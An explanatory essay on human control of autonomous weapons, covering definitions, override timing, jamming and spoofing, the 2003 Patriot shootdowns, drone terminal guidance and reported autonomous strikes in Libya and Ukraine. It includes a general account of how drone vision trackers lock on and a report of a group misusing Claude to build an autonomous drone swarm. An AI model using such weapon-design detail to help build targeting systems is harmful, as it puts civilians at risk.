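# Keeping autonomous weapons under human control: override, hacking and system independence

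## What it means to control a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The idea predates the public debate about it. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, goes back to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that it would lead to self-guided boats and torpedoes. In the 1980s, the US military fielded Navy ship guns and Army Patriot missile batteries that could detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any human. Part of the current interest comes from radio interference. Supporters expect such weapons to keep operating where communications are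 poor or absent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

Whoever activates a weapon that selects its own targets gives a machine part of the decision to attack, and may need to take that decision back. That person needs to know whether an order to stop will arrive and work, whether the enemy could also send orders, and what the weapon will do if no orders reach it. The answers depend on how much of the attack the machine performs.

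### Find, identify, select, engage

An attack has roughly four steps: finding an object, such as a blip on a radar screen or a warm shape in an infrared picture; identifying it, for example as an anti-ship missile rather than an airliner; selecting it as the target; and engaging it, which means applying force. A person or a machine can perform any of them. A pilot who spots a truck on a drone's video feed and steers a bomb onto it performs all four. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and the militaries of more than twenty other countries use against incoming missiles, performs all four without operator input and also checks whether it has destroyed the target.

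Selection is the step that matters most in defining autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the capacity to select a target without a human as the core of the concept, and recounts two years of argument at the UN over whether to add the word "identify" alongside "select". Selection is also the least clearly defined of the four steps. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that in military doctrine selection happens in stages. Under NATO's procedure, staff officers gradually narrow a pool of candidates until a commander approves what is left. An autonomous weapon enters near the end, after people have chosen a category of target, and compares its sensor data with a stored description until something matches. Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon never automates selection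 completely, and that a good definition would describe how operator and machine divide the work. That seems right, and it means that people must exercise much of their control before launch if they are to exercise it at all.

Software that only recommends targets to people applies no force, so it falls outside every definition discussed here. But Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that such tools, with humans formally in charge, may lead to many more civilian deaths while regulators focus on "autonomous weapons".

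### The American definitions and the Red Cross one

The US military has the most detailed vocabulary, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive uses "autonomous weapon system" in the sense given at the start. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still track objects, rank them, time the shot, and steer itself through the last part of the attack (terminal guidance). An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is still autonomous because it selects and attacks targets unless somebody stops it.

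The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the term "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator has chosen the formation, and autonomous if the operator has chosen only the model and the weapon searches for tanks of that model. The directive also classes a "fire and forget" missile that locks on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. The missile's classification therefore depends on the crew's aim and timing, and the definition does not require the missile to be able to distinguish a warship from a ferry.

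The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, applies this to a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. The same missile is semi-autonomous when an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, and autonomous when the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself. In a later UN submission, the United States defended classifying weapons by function rather than sophistication, because any technical threshold would soon be out of date. Britain's defence ministry once did define them by sophistication. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, its 2011 definition required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", a test that the air-defence guns of the 1980s would plainly fail.

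The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons by what triggers them. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls a weapon autonomous if, after a human activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised "target profile", such as a shape, an infrared or radar signature, or a speed and direction typical of some military vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), from the British disarmament group Article 36, had proposed the profile as part of such a definition. As a result, according to the ICRC (2026), the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

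The two approaches usually classify weapons the same way. Both exclude weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen. They differ on mines: the ICRC counts a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because it responds to weight or vibration with no further human decision, while the American directive excludes mines by name. Different definitions also explain an apparent factual disagreement. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", while the ICRC considers them already in use, referring to mines, ship-defence guns and some loitering munitions.

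In September 2026 the UN's expert group on these weapons agreed on wording that covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating it. According to the UN's machine-made transcript, the Chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have determined from a class of targets within which the system chooses, which is close to the American distinction. But a capability test suits the tank-hunting missile poorly, because the missile can always search for itself, even when its operator has picked the tank. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warns that the wording, read literally, could cover a distant sensor merely because its data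 might one day be used in an attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and journalists often use simpler labels. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot engage until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", it engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it engages and nobody can intervene.

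These labels don't indicate whether anyone can stop a weapon after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and includes fire-and-forget missiles among them. A missile that nobody can recall therefore gets the most reassuring of the three labels, because a person chose its target before launch. The Israeli-made Harpy drone, which hunts for radars, gets the most alarming one, although a person decided when and where to launch it. The labels do reflect a real difference, since the missile's operator chose a specific target and the Harpy's operator chose only a category of target.

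In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements and a four-star general who both wrongly believed that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision. Allen notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, which instead requires a high-level review of most new autonomous weapons.

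"On the loop" has a different weakness, which is that a person may have a stop button but lack the time or information to use it sensibly. A 2024 UN draft tried to close one such gap by also covering weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is, based on its discretion in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This is an improvement for regulators, but a commander still would not know from the answer whether the weapon will follow commands.

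### Three parts of controllability

Controllability has three parts. A controllable weapon obeys its operators, obeys nobody else, and stays within set bounds when it receives no orders.

A weapon under human control must obey its operators, including when they override it by ordering it to stop or change what it is doing after activation. It must also obey nobody else, which rules out takeover, in which an unauthorised party gains the power to command it. Jamming and spoofing interfere with the weapon without giving anyone command of it. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, so the operators' orders do not arrive. Spoofing feeds the weapon false signals that it accepts as real, such as a false satellite position. A spoofed weapon can leave its bounds, which are limits on place, time, type of target and number of attacks, while still, in a sense, following instructions.

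The American directive already contains all of these demands. It requires that operators have clear procedures to deactivate functions, that designers guard against "unauthorized parties", and that a weapon end an engagement or get new input from its operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. The ICRC (2019) found similar requirements in civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars, which call for human supervision, a means of deactivation or a fail-safe, predictability and limits on operation. Civilian engineers, however, do not usually face an opponent who is trying to defeat the machine.

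More general work on control helps explain why one part is not enough. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control always depends on who has it and at what level, so a commander can lose control of one drone and still control the battle. They also argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without an AI system gaining any. Similarly, when jamming cuts the link to a weapon, the operator loses control without the enemy gaining it.

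Four cases show how the parts come apart.

| Weapon | Obeys its operators after launch or activation | Obeys nobody else | Stays within bounds without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile with no recall | No | Yes | Largely |
| Remotely piloted drone with an open radio link | Yes, while the link lasts | No | Only if programmed to |
| Supervised air-defence gun | Yes, given time | Largely, if outsiders cannot reach its controls | Partly |
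| Radar-hunting munition with no link | No | Yes | Depends entirely on the limits set before launch |

The homing missile has no receiver for commands, so nobody can take it over or recall it. A decoy may still mislead it, but that doesn't give anyone control of it. The missile is tolerable because its flight is short and a person has just chosen its target.

The drone, by contrast, does not select targets, so none of the definitions above treats it as autonomous, and its pilot can turn it around at any moment. But if the drone does not check who is sending commands, anyone with the right transmitter has the same power. When contact ends, the drone does whatever it was programmed to do on losing the link. If nobody programmed a response, nobody has set limits on what it does. People who worry only about autonomy would miss these problems.

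An air-defence gun such as the Phalanx is fully autonomous once switched on, but its crew can cancel or suspend firing, its controls can stay on board, and it moves only with the ship. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and many of these weapons are fixed in place. The gun's weakness is that it keeps engaging whatever matches its target profile if the crew give no order. Its limits then have to come from a short range, a narrow profile and someone's decision about when to switch it on.

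The radar-hunting Harpy has nearly the same row in the table as the homing missile, but few people would be equally comfortable with both. In its autonomous mode, Allen writes, the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars, and then attack the source. If no one can call it off, its bounds have to hold for that long rather than for the missile's short flight, and meanwhile a truce may begin or friendly troops may capture the radar and switch it on. At least for weapons that can't be recalled, the American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous marks this difference in how much the bounds have to cover.

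### Accuracy, lawfulness and "meaningful human control"

An accurate weapon hits what it aims at, but it may aim at the wrong target. A radar-hunting weapon that flies straight into a captured radar is accurate, yet this can still be an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. A crew may also have full control of a gun that misses half the time. The ICRC distinguishes reliability in selecting a target from accuracy in striking it, and traces performance through the target profile, the sensor, the software and the strike. A fault in any of these can cause an unintended attack, so accuracy helps to keep a weapon within its bounds, but it does not make a commander any more able to call the weapon off.

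Control does not guarantee lawful use, since an obedient weapon will carry out a war crime if its operator orders one. But lawful use does depend on control. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is tantamount to blind firing, and so unlawful. How much control the law requires after launch is disputed. The ICRC holds that users must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon, which is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object attacked, so it cannot end before the weapon has found that object. The ICRC's position makes compliance depend mainly on those limits, whereas Sari's requires either a person with a live link or the weapon itself to finish the verification. The ICRC rejects leaving legal judgements to machines.

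Campaigners made the phrase "meaningful human control" famous. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36 on British weapons and concede that it still has no accepted definition. Their own account combines three elements, which are human understanding of the system, the ability to intervene, and the tracing of responsibility to a person. UN drafts instead use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both phrases concern how people ought to take part in decisions about force. Controllability is narrower and closer to engineering. It does not require the operator to think hard or be answerable afterwards, so a weapon could be fully controllable even if an officer approved every strike without reading the details. But it does include resistance to an enemy's commands, which Liu and Xu's three elements leave out.

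Neither phrase makes clear whether someone must be able to intervene throughout a weapon's use. Turkey said at the UN in 2026 that references to control should not require constant, direct control in every phase of use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* is stricter, arguing that input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use and that weapons may have to work at human speed to allow it. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomes deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms as ways to limit an attack but cautions against treating them as a solution in themselves.

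### Always and never

The parts of controllability can also conflict. Planners of nuclear command long ago faced this as the "always/never" problem, in which a weapon must always work when a legitimate order comes and never work otherwise. Coded locks on warheads help prevent unauthorized use, but they can also block a legitimate order if a lock fails or its code is missing.

With checks of a given quality, a designer has to choose between accepting fewer false orders and refusing fewer genuine ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon checks each order once, accepting 95 of every 100 genuine orders and 1 of every 100 false ones. If the designer adds a second, independent check of the same quality and requires an order to pass both, the weapon accepts only 1 false order in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), but it also accepts fewer genuine orders, about 90 in 100 (0.95 × 0.95), so refusals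 nearly double. If passing either check is enough, the weapon refuses 1 genuine order in 400 but accepts about 2 false ones in 100. A better check can reduce both kinds of error. The two-check figures assume that the checks are independent, but an enemy who has beaten one may find the second easier to beat than those figures imply.

With autonomous weapons, the order to stop also raises this problem, because operators want their own stop order always to work and an enemy's imitation of it never to work. A receiver for stop orders gives the enemy another way into the weapon, but leaving it out, as with the homing missile, also prevents the operator from stopping the weapon. Designers face a similar choice over what the weapon should do when it loses contact. Breaking off the attack is safer for bystanders but lets anyone with a jammer disarm the weapon. If the weapon carries on instead, jamming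 will not protect its target, but commanders who change their minds will be unable to call off the attack.

The timing also differs from the nuclear case. A nuclear warhead is kept ready for an order that may never come, so its designers can build in slow and elaborate checks. An air-defence gun has to respond within seconds, and it may have to fire at one object but not the next.

The American directive's glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It gives no figure for "acceptable". The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

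## How AI is used in weapons today

The oldest autonomous weapons still in service use little of what people now call AI. A Phalanx gun calculates an object's speed and course from radar echoes and compares them with criteria that engineers wrote and the crew can adjust. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, came into weapons largely to interpret camera images, because nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle and in every light. AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons have been used in places including Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report on the UN talks (Le Poidevin, 2026).

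The main types divide the work between people and machines as follows.

| Weapon | What people decide | What the machine decides | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | When to allow automatic fire, and what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Hold fire or switch it off |
| Aegis ship defence | Rules and mode; in slower modes, each shot | Ranking of threats; in automatic mode, the shot | Block firing |
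| Patriot ground defence | Mode; in semi-automatic mode, each launch | Classification and ranking; in automatic mode, the launch | Hold fire or change mode |
| Harpy radar hunter | Launch, search area and types of radar | Which radar to attack | No means in autonomous mode |
| Small drone with terminal guidance | Which object to attack | How to follow and hit it | Steer away, while the link lasts |
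| Armed uncrewed aircraft flying with piloted jets | The task and, by stated policy, each use of a weapon | Flight path and position | Send an order over the data link |
| Swarm | Usually the target or area, and permission to attack | Which drone does what, and when | Recall it, if the order reaches every drone |

### Air defence and radar hunters

Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, connects a ship's radars to its missiles. Officers load rules in advance for how the system should treat a contact, based on its speed, height and direction. Patriot does similar work on land. Both systems track objects, rank them by threat and recommend shots. If the crew has chosen a semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the criteria unless a person stops it.

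The same missile battery can therefore be semi-autonomous at one time and autonomous at another, and someone watching a launch could not tell which mode it was in. Even when a crew must approve each shot, it can approve one at an object that the computer has misclassified, a danger shown by the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

The Harpy does not let people choose its mode after launch. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, also sells the Harop, a related munition with a camera and a radio link that let an operator pick the target and call off the attack.

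These weapons search for targets with distinctive features. Few objects other than a missile fly straight at a ship at several hundred metres a second, and an air-defence radar emits a recognisable signal. Such target profiles rule out many civilian objects, though civilians can still come to harm, for instance when an airliner crosses defended airspace. Military trucks, people and fuel tanks are harder to identify because they often look like civilian ones.

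### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a small attack drone flies it by watching video from its camera. The video often cuts out near the target, because the drone drops behind trees or buildings and because jammers drown out the signal. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot.

The operator marks an object in the video, such as a truck, and the software draws a box around it and stores the image inside. In each new frame, a small vision model on the drone searches near the box's last position for the patch that best matches the stored image, and moves the box there. The drone then steers to bring the centre of the box to the centre of the picture. It repeats this search and correction many times a second until it hits something.

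Following an object is easier than recognising one. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second and takes 30 pictures a second moves about 80 centimetres between pictures, so a truck it is following looks almost the same from one picture to the next. The software only has to find the same patch of the image again, without identifying it as a truck, so a cheap onboard computer can do the job. But because the software does not identify the truck, it can start following the wrong object if smoke hides the truck or a similar one passes in front of it. The drone will then steer at that object just as steadily, causing an unintended engagement even though nobody meant to let the machine choose a target.

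A weapon selects its own target when software, rather than a person, determines which object it tracks. Some drones help their operators by outlining everything that resembles a vehicle. If the operator picks one of the outlines, a person has still selected the target, though perhaps with a bias towards the objects the software outlined. The distinction is harder to draw when the tracker loses the target and searches for it again. It is still carrying out the operator's choice if it accepts only a close match to the stored image, but it has selected a new target if it accepts the nearest vehicle. If the operator gives the drone only an area to search, the machine selects the target from the start.

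The same camera and computer can support all of these arrangements, so a software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that up to the summer of 2026, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

The operator can cancel the lock and steer the drone away as long as it still receives commands. This is impossible once the link fails, which is the situation armies buy terminal guidance to handle.

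### Uncrewed wingmen and swarms

Air forces are also developing armed, uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters. Software flies the aircraft, keeps its position and avoids collisions, while a person in another aircraft or on the ground assigns tasks and authorises the use of weapons. In a trial over Australia in December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with a piloted fighter and a radar aircraft. The American equivalents made their first flights that year. Most of the public evidence comes from trials like this one, so the division of labour in the table reflects what air forces say they intend. Nobody has yet shown that it would work in a war in which the enemy jams the data link.

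Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves, though the word is also used loosely for any large number of drones arriving together. Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021. Ukrainian units have flown small groups whose software decides which drone strikes and when, but this is not target selection, because people have already chosen the target. If people specify only a class of target, such as artillery, and the drones find the guns and divide them up, the group is selecting targets, even though the choice may not come from any single drone.

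Recalling a swarm is harder than recalling one aircraft. The order has to reach every drone, directly or through its neighbours, and a drone that does not receive it may carry on alone.

### Software that proposes targets

Much military AI has no weapon attached. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems, which process data to help people decide, back to the 1970s. A recent example it gives is MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir. The system combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts, and uses vision models to detect and follow objects. Palantir says it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing without checking it. They raise a similar doubt about Clearview AI,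 which offered Ukraine a face-recognition system built on a claimed 2 billion images from Russian social media. The system's reliability remains unclear.

When decision-support software proposes a target, no attack follows unless a person orders it, whereas a supervised gun in automatic mode fires on a target it detects if nobody intervenes. A commander can therefore stop the software from causing harm by withholding the order, which seems like a stronger form of control than any stop button.

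The war in Iran showed why that may not be enough. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The debate followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and a deadly strike on a school at Minab. The strike helps show where to look for the mistake, though it does not in itself establish that software proposed the school as a target. The US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in that campaign, and a Tomahawk flies to an aim point that people have given it. If that point is a school, the missile can work perfectly and still kill children. The fault then lies earlier, perhaps in an out-of-date map, in software that misread a picture, or with an officer who approved the target without checking.

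Such mistakes are more likely to get through when there are more proposals to review. Suppose, with invented figures, that one proposal in twenty is wrong and that reviewers catch four out of five wrong ones. At 20 proposals a day, one bad target gets past them every five days. At 1,000 a day, the same software and equally careful reviewers let through ten bad targets daily. In practice, the reviewers would have less time for each proposal and would probably catch fewer mistakes. Wood and colleagues also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. People would not necessarily choose better without the software, since a planner with less information makes mistakes too. But the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much judgement went into them.

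Wood and colleagues mainly argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, as targeting shows. Reviewing proposed targets more slowly would not make a Harpy recallable, and a recall switch on every missile would not correct a bad target list. The categories can merge, however. If an army connected the software's list directly to its launchers and removed the approval step, the combined system would select and engage targets by itself, and would fit the wording that the UN's experts agreed in September 2026.

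### What language models do

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have so far appeared mostly in decision support. According to Wood and colleagues, companies advertise them for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining results, and Palantir describes a feature of MetaConstellation that lets users ask questions in plain English. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has offered its models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir since 2024.

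More detail has come from reports of people using such models against the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists cases in China, Russia and Yemen in which people used Claude to develop weapons software or to support intelligence work and procurement for weapons programmes. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, told Reuters that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software.

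In a separate post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, asks whether AI can help with the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage. The team takes the misuse cases as a sign that it can. But helping an engineer or analyst with a step is different from performing that step in battle.

One Russian project came closer to putting a language model in charge. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a small group of freelancers used Claude's coding tool to write and test software for a swarm of exploding drones. Their design included a shared memory for the swarm, terminal guidance that could also give the command to detonate, and a small language model aboard each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. A vision model classified objects as friendly or enemy, and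 Russian equipment was listed as friendly. Anthropic said that the system could select targets without human involvement and that its target classes included "person".

The developers intended to use Claude to write the code, and it would not have run on the drones themselves. They had a simulator and a rented server, and the account describes no use in combat. They said they had funding from the Russian defence ministry and a state research fund, but Anthropic could not confirm this. The case is good evidence that a small group will try to build such a weapon with commercial tools, though it does little to show that the weapon would have worked. No account here describes a language model selecting and striking a target in war.

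### Reported attacks without a human choice

Reporters have several times announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but which killing was first depends heavily on the definition used. The Red Cross counts landmines as autonomous weapons, and they have killed people for generations. The recent reports are about a narrower category, drones that use cameras and learned patterns to find people, vehicles or other objects on the ground.

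In the best-known case, an autonomous weapon may have attacked people in Libya in 2020, but the public record does not establish that it did. In March 2021 the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down the convoys and soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers then reported that a robot had killed somebody by its own decision, which the panel had not claimed. The panel documented that the drone was in Libya and described what it could do, but did not identify a strike that a Kargu-2 had carried out in autonomous mode or a person who had died in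 one. Because the panel wrote "or", its account also allows that remotely piloted aircraft did the killing. The manufacturer later said that the drone needs an operator's command to attack.

A more specific claim, from Ukraine, rests mainly on one person's account. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and had killed two Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the chosen area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the attack as fact and calls the ten drones a swarm. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes it as a one-off, with the caveat "if true".

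The caution seems right. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection to their operators and sent back no video, so nobody could have watched them choose their targets, and whoever counted the dead must have done so by other means. A manufacturer also benefits from a reputation for advanced weapons. On the other hand, announcing an attack that appears to conflict with national policy carries some risk, which makes the claim slightly more credible. Tom's Hardware notes that Ukraine bans its drones from making the final decision to attack a person without human involvement, though officials were discussing looser rules with companies. If the account is accurate, the operators controlled only where and when the drones were launched.

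The physical evidence is better for an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of several Molniya drones and concluded that they had chosen their final targets themselves. Meduza reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Each wreck shown to reporters contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images that helped it stay on course. They said its code also showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise and attack.

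The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it could have been flying to fixed coordinates or controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The minicomputer might have been used only for navigation. The code is the most important evidence because it concerns target selection, but the public knows of it through experts from a country at war with Russia. The New York Times photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

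Even if the experts are right, the drone may have chosen very little itself. They believe an operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picks out something like a propane tank. If the station was the target and the tank only the point to hit, the American definitions could class the drone as semi-autonomous, like a missile that steers itself to the weakest part of a ship. If the drone would have attacked any tank it recognised on the way, it was autonomous. The available accounts do not show which description fits, but in either case a person decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

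The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the propane tanks, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), so on the published account it did not select the people it killed. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts nevertheless believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. An operator watching the video might have seen the wall or the people and turned the drone away, but no one could do so because the drone had no receiver.

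Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's own position is less clear than its ban suggests. Military officials maintain that people still decide when to use lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). Developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Both the officials and Fedorov can be right if they were describing ordinary operations and he was describing trials. By late August, nobody had reported a death from the Crimean tests.

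## Human override and the time it needs

To override a weapon, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to step in and send a command. The weapon then has to receive the command and obey it. These steps happen one after another, so if any of them fails, the weapon keeps doing what it was doing, and a delay in one step leaves less time for the rest. The durations in this table are invented for the example that follows.

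| Step | How it can fail | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices | Long quiet hours have dulled attention, or the screen shows nothing unusual | 5 |
| The operator understands | The screen shows the computer's conclusion but not the evidence for it | 20 |
| The operator decides | Training or rules favour firing, or the person with authority is elsewhere | 10 |
| The operator sends the command | The control is hard to reach, or does something the operator does not expect | 3 |
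| The weapon receives it | Jamming or damage has cut the link | 1 |
| The weapon obeys | The software is faulty, or the shot is past recall | 1 |

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile at 25 km, and the ship must engage it by the time it is 5 km away. The missile covers those 20 km in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, but in only 22 seconds at 900. The crew in the table need 40 seconds to check an object and block the shot, so they have 27 seconds to spare against the slower missile but are 18 seconds short against the faster one. A better button would hardly help, because pressing it takes only three of the 40 seconds. The radar would have to detect the faster missile at 41 km to give the crew enough time, which is impossible if the missile flies low enough to stay behind the horizon until it is closer.

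If time runs out in semi-automatic mode, the weapon holds its fire, and a real missile gets through. In automatic mode it fires, even if the object is a friendly aircraft that the crew would have recognised with another 20 seconds.

Even people who are closely involved can understand a situation too late. Task & Purpose reported that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles. The ship destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "bittersweet", but according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw the disaster coming too late for the call to prevent it.

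### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile struck a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The battery's screen had shown its crew the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

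The crew had about one minute to decide, close to the time available for the slower missile above. They lacked information that could have shown the computer was wrong. The battery had sent the aircraft a "friend or foe" query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

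The British inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based the criteria on such missiles from around the world, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met the criteria. The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry concluded that if this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody was disciplined.

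Commanders then put launchers on standby to get a second look before any shot. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led the US Army's later work on crew vigilance, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This crude override failed on 2 April.

That day two US Navy F/A-18 jets were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The missiles killed the pilot,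 Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command did not explain how the operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false track and no ballistic missile existed. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the jet. This account explains what Central Command did not, and Hawley had studied the incident for the Army, though he published this version 14 years afterwards. If he is right, the officer had enough authority and a working link, but did not know that the order would cause a launch.

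A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. After one crew engaged an F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for not aborting the missile. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

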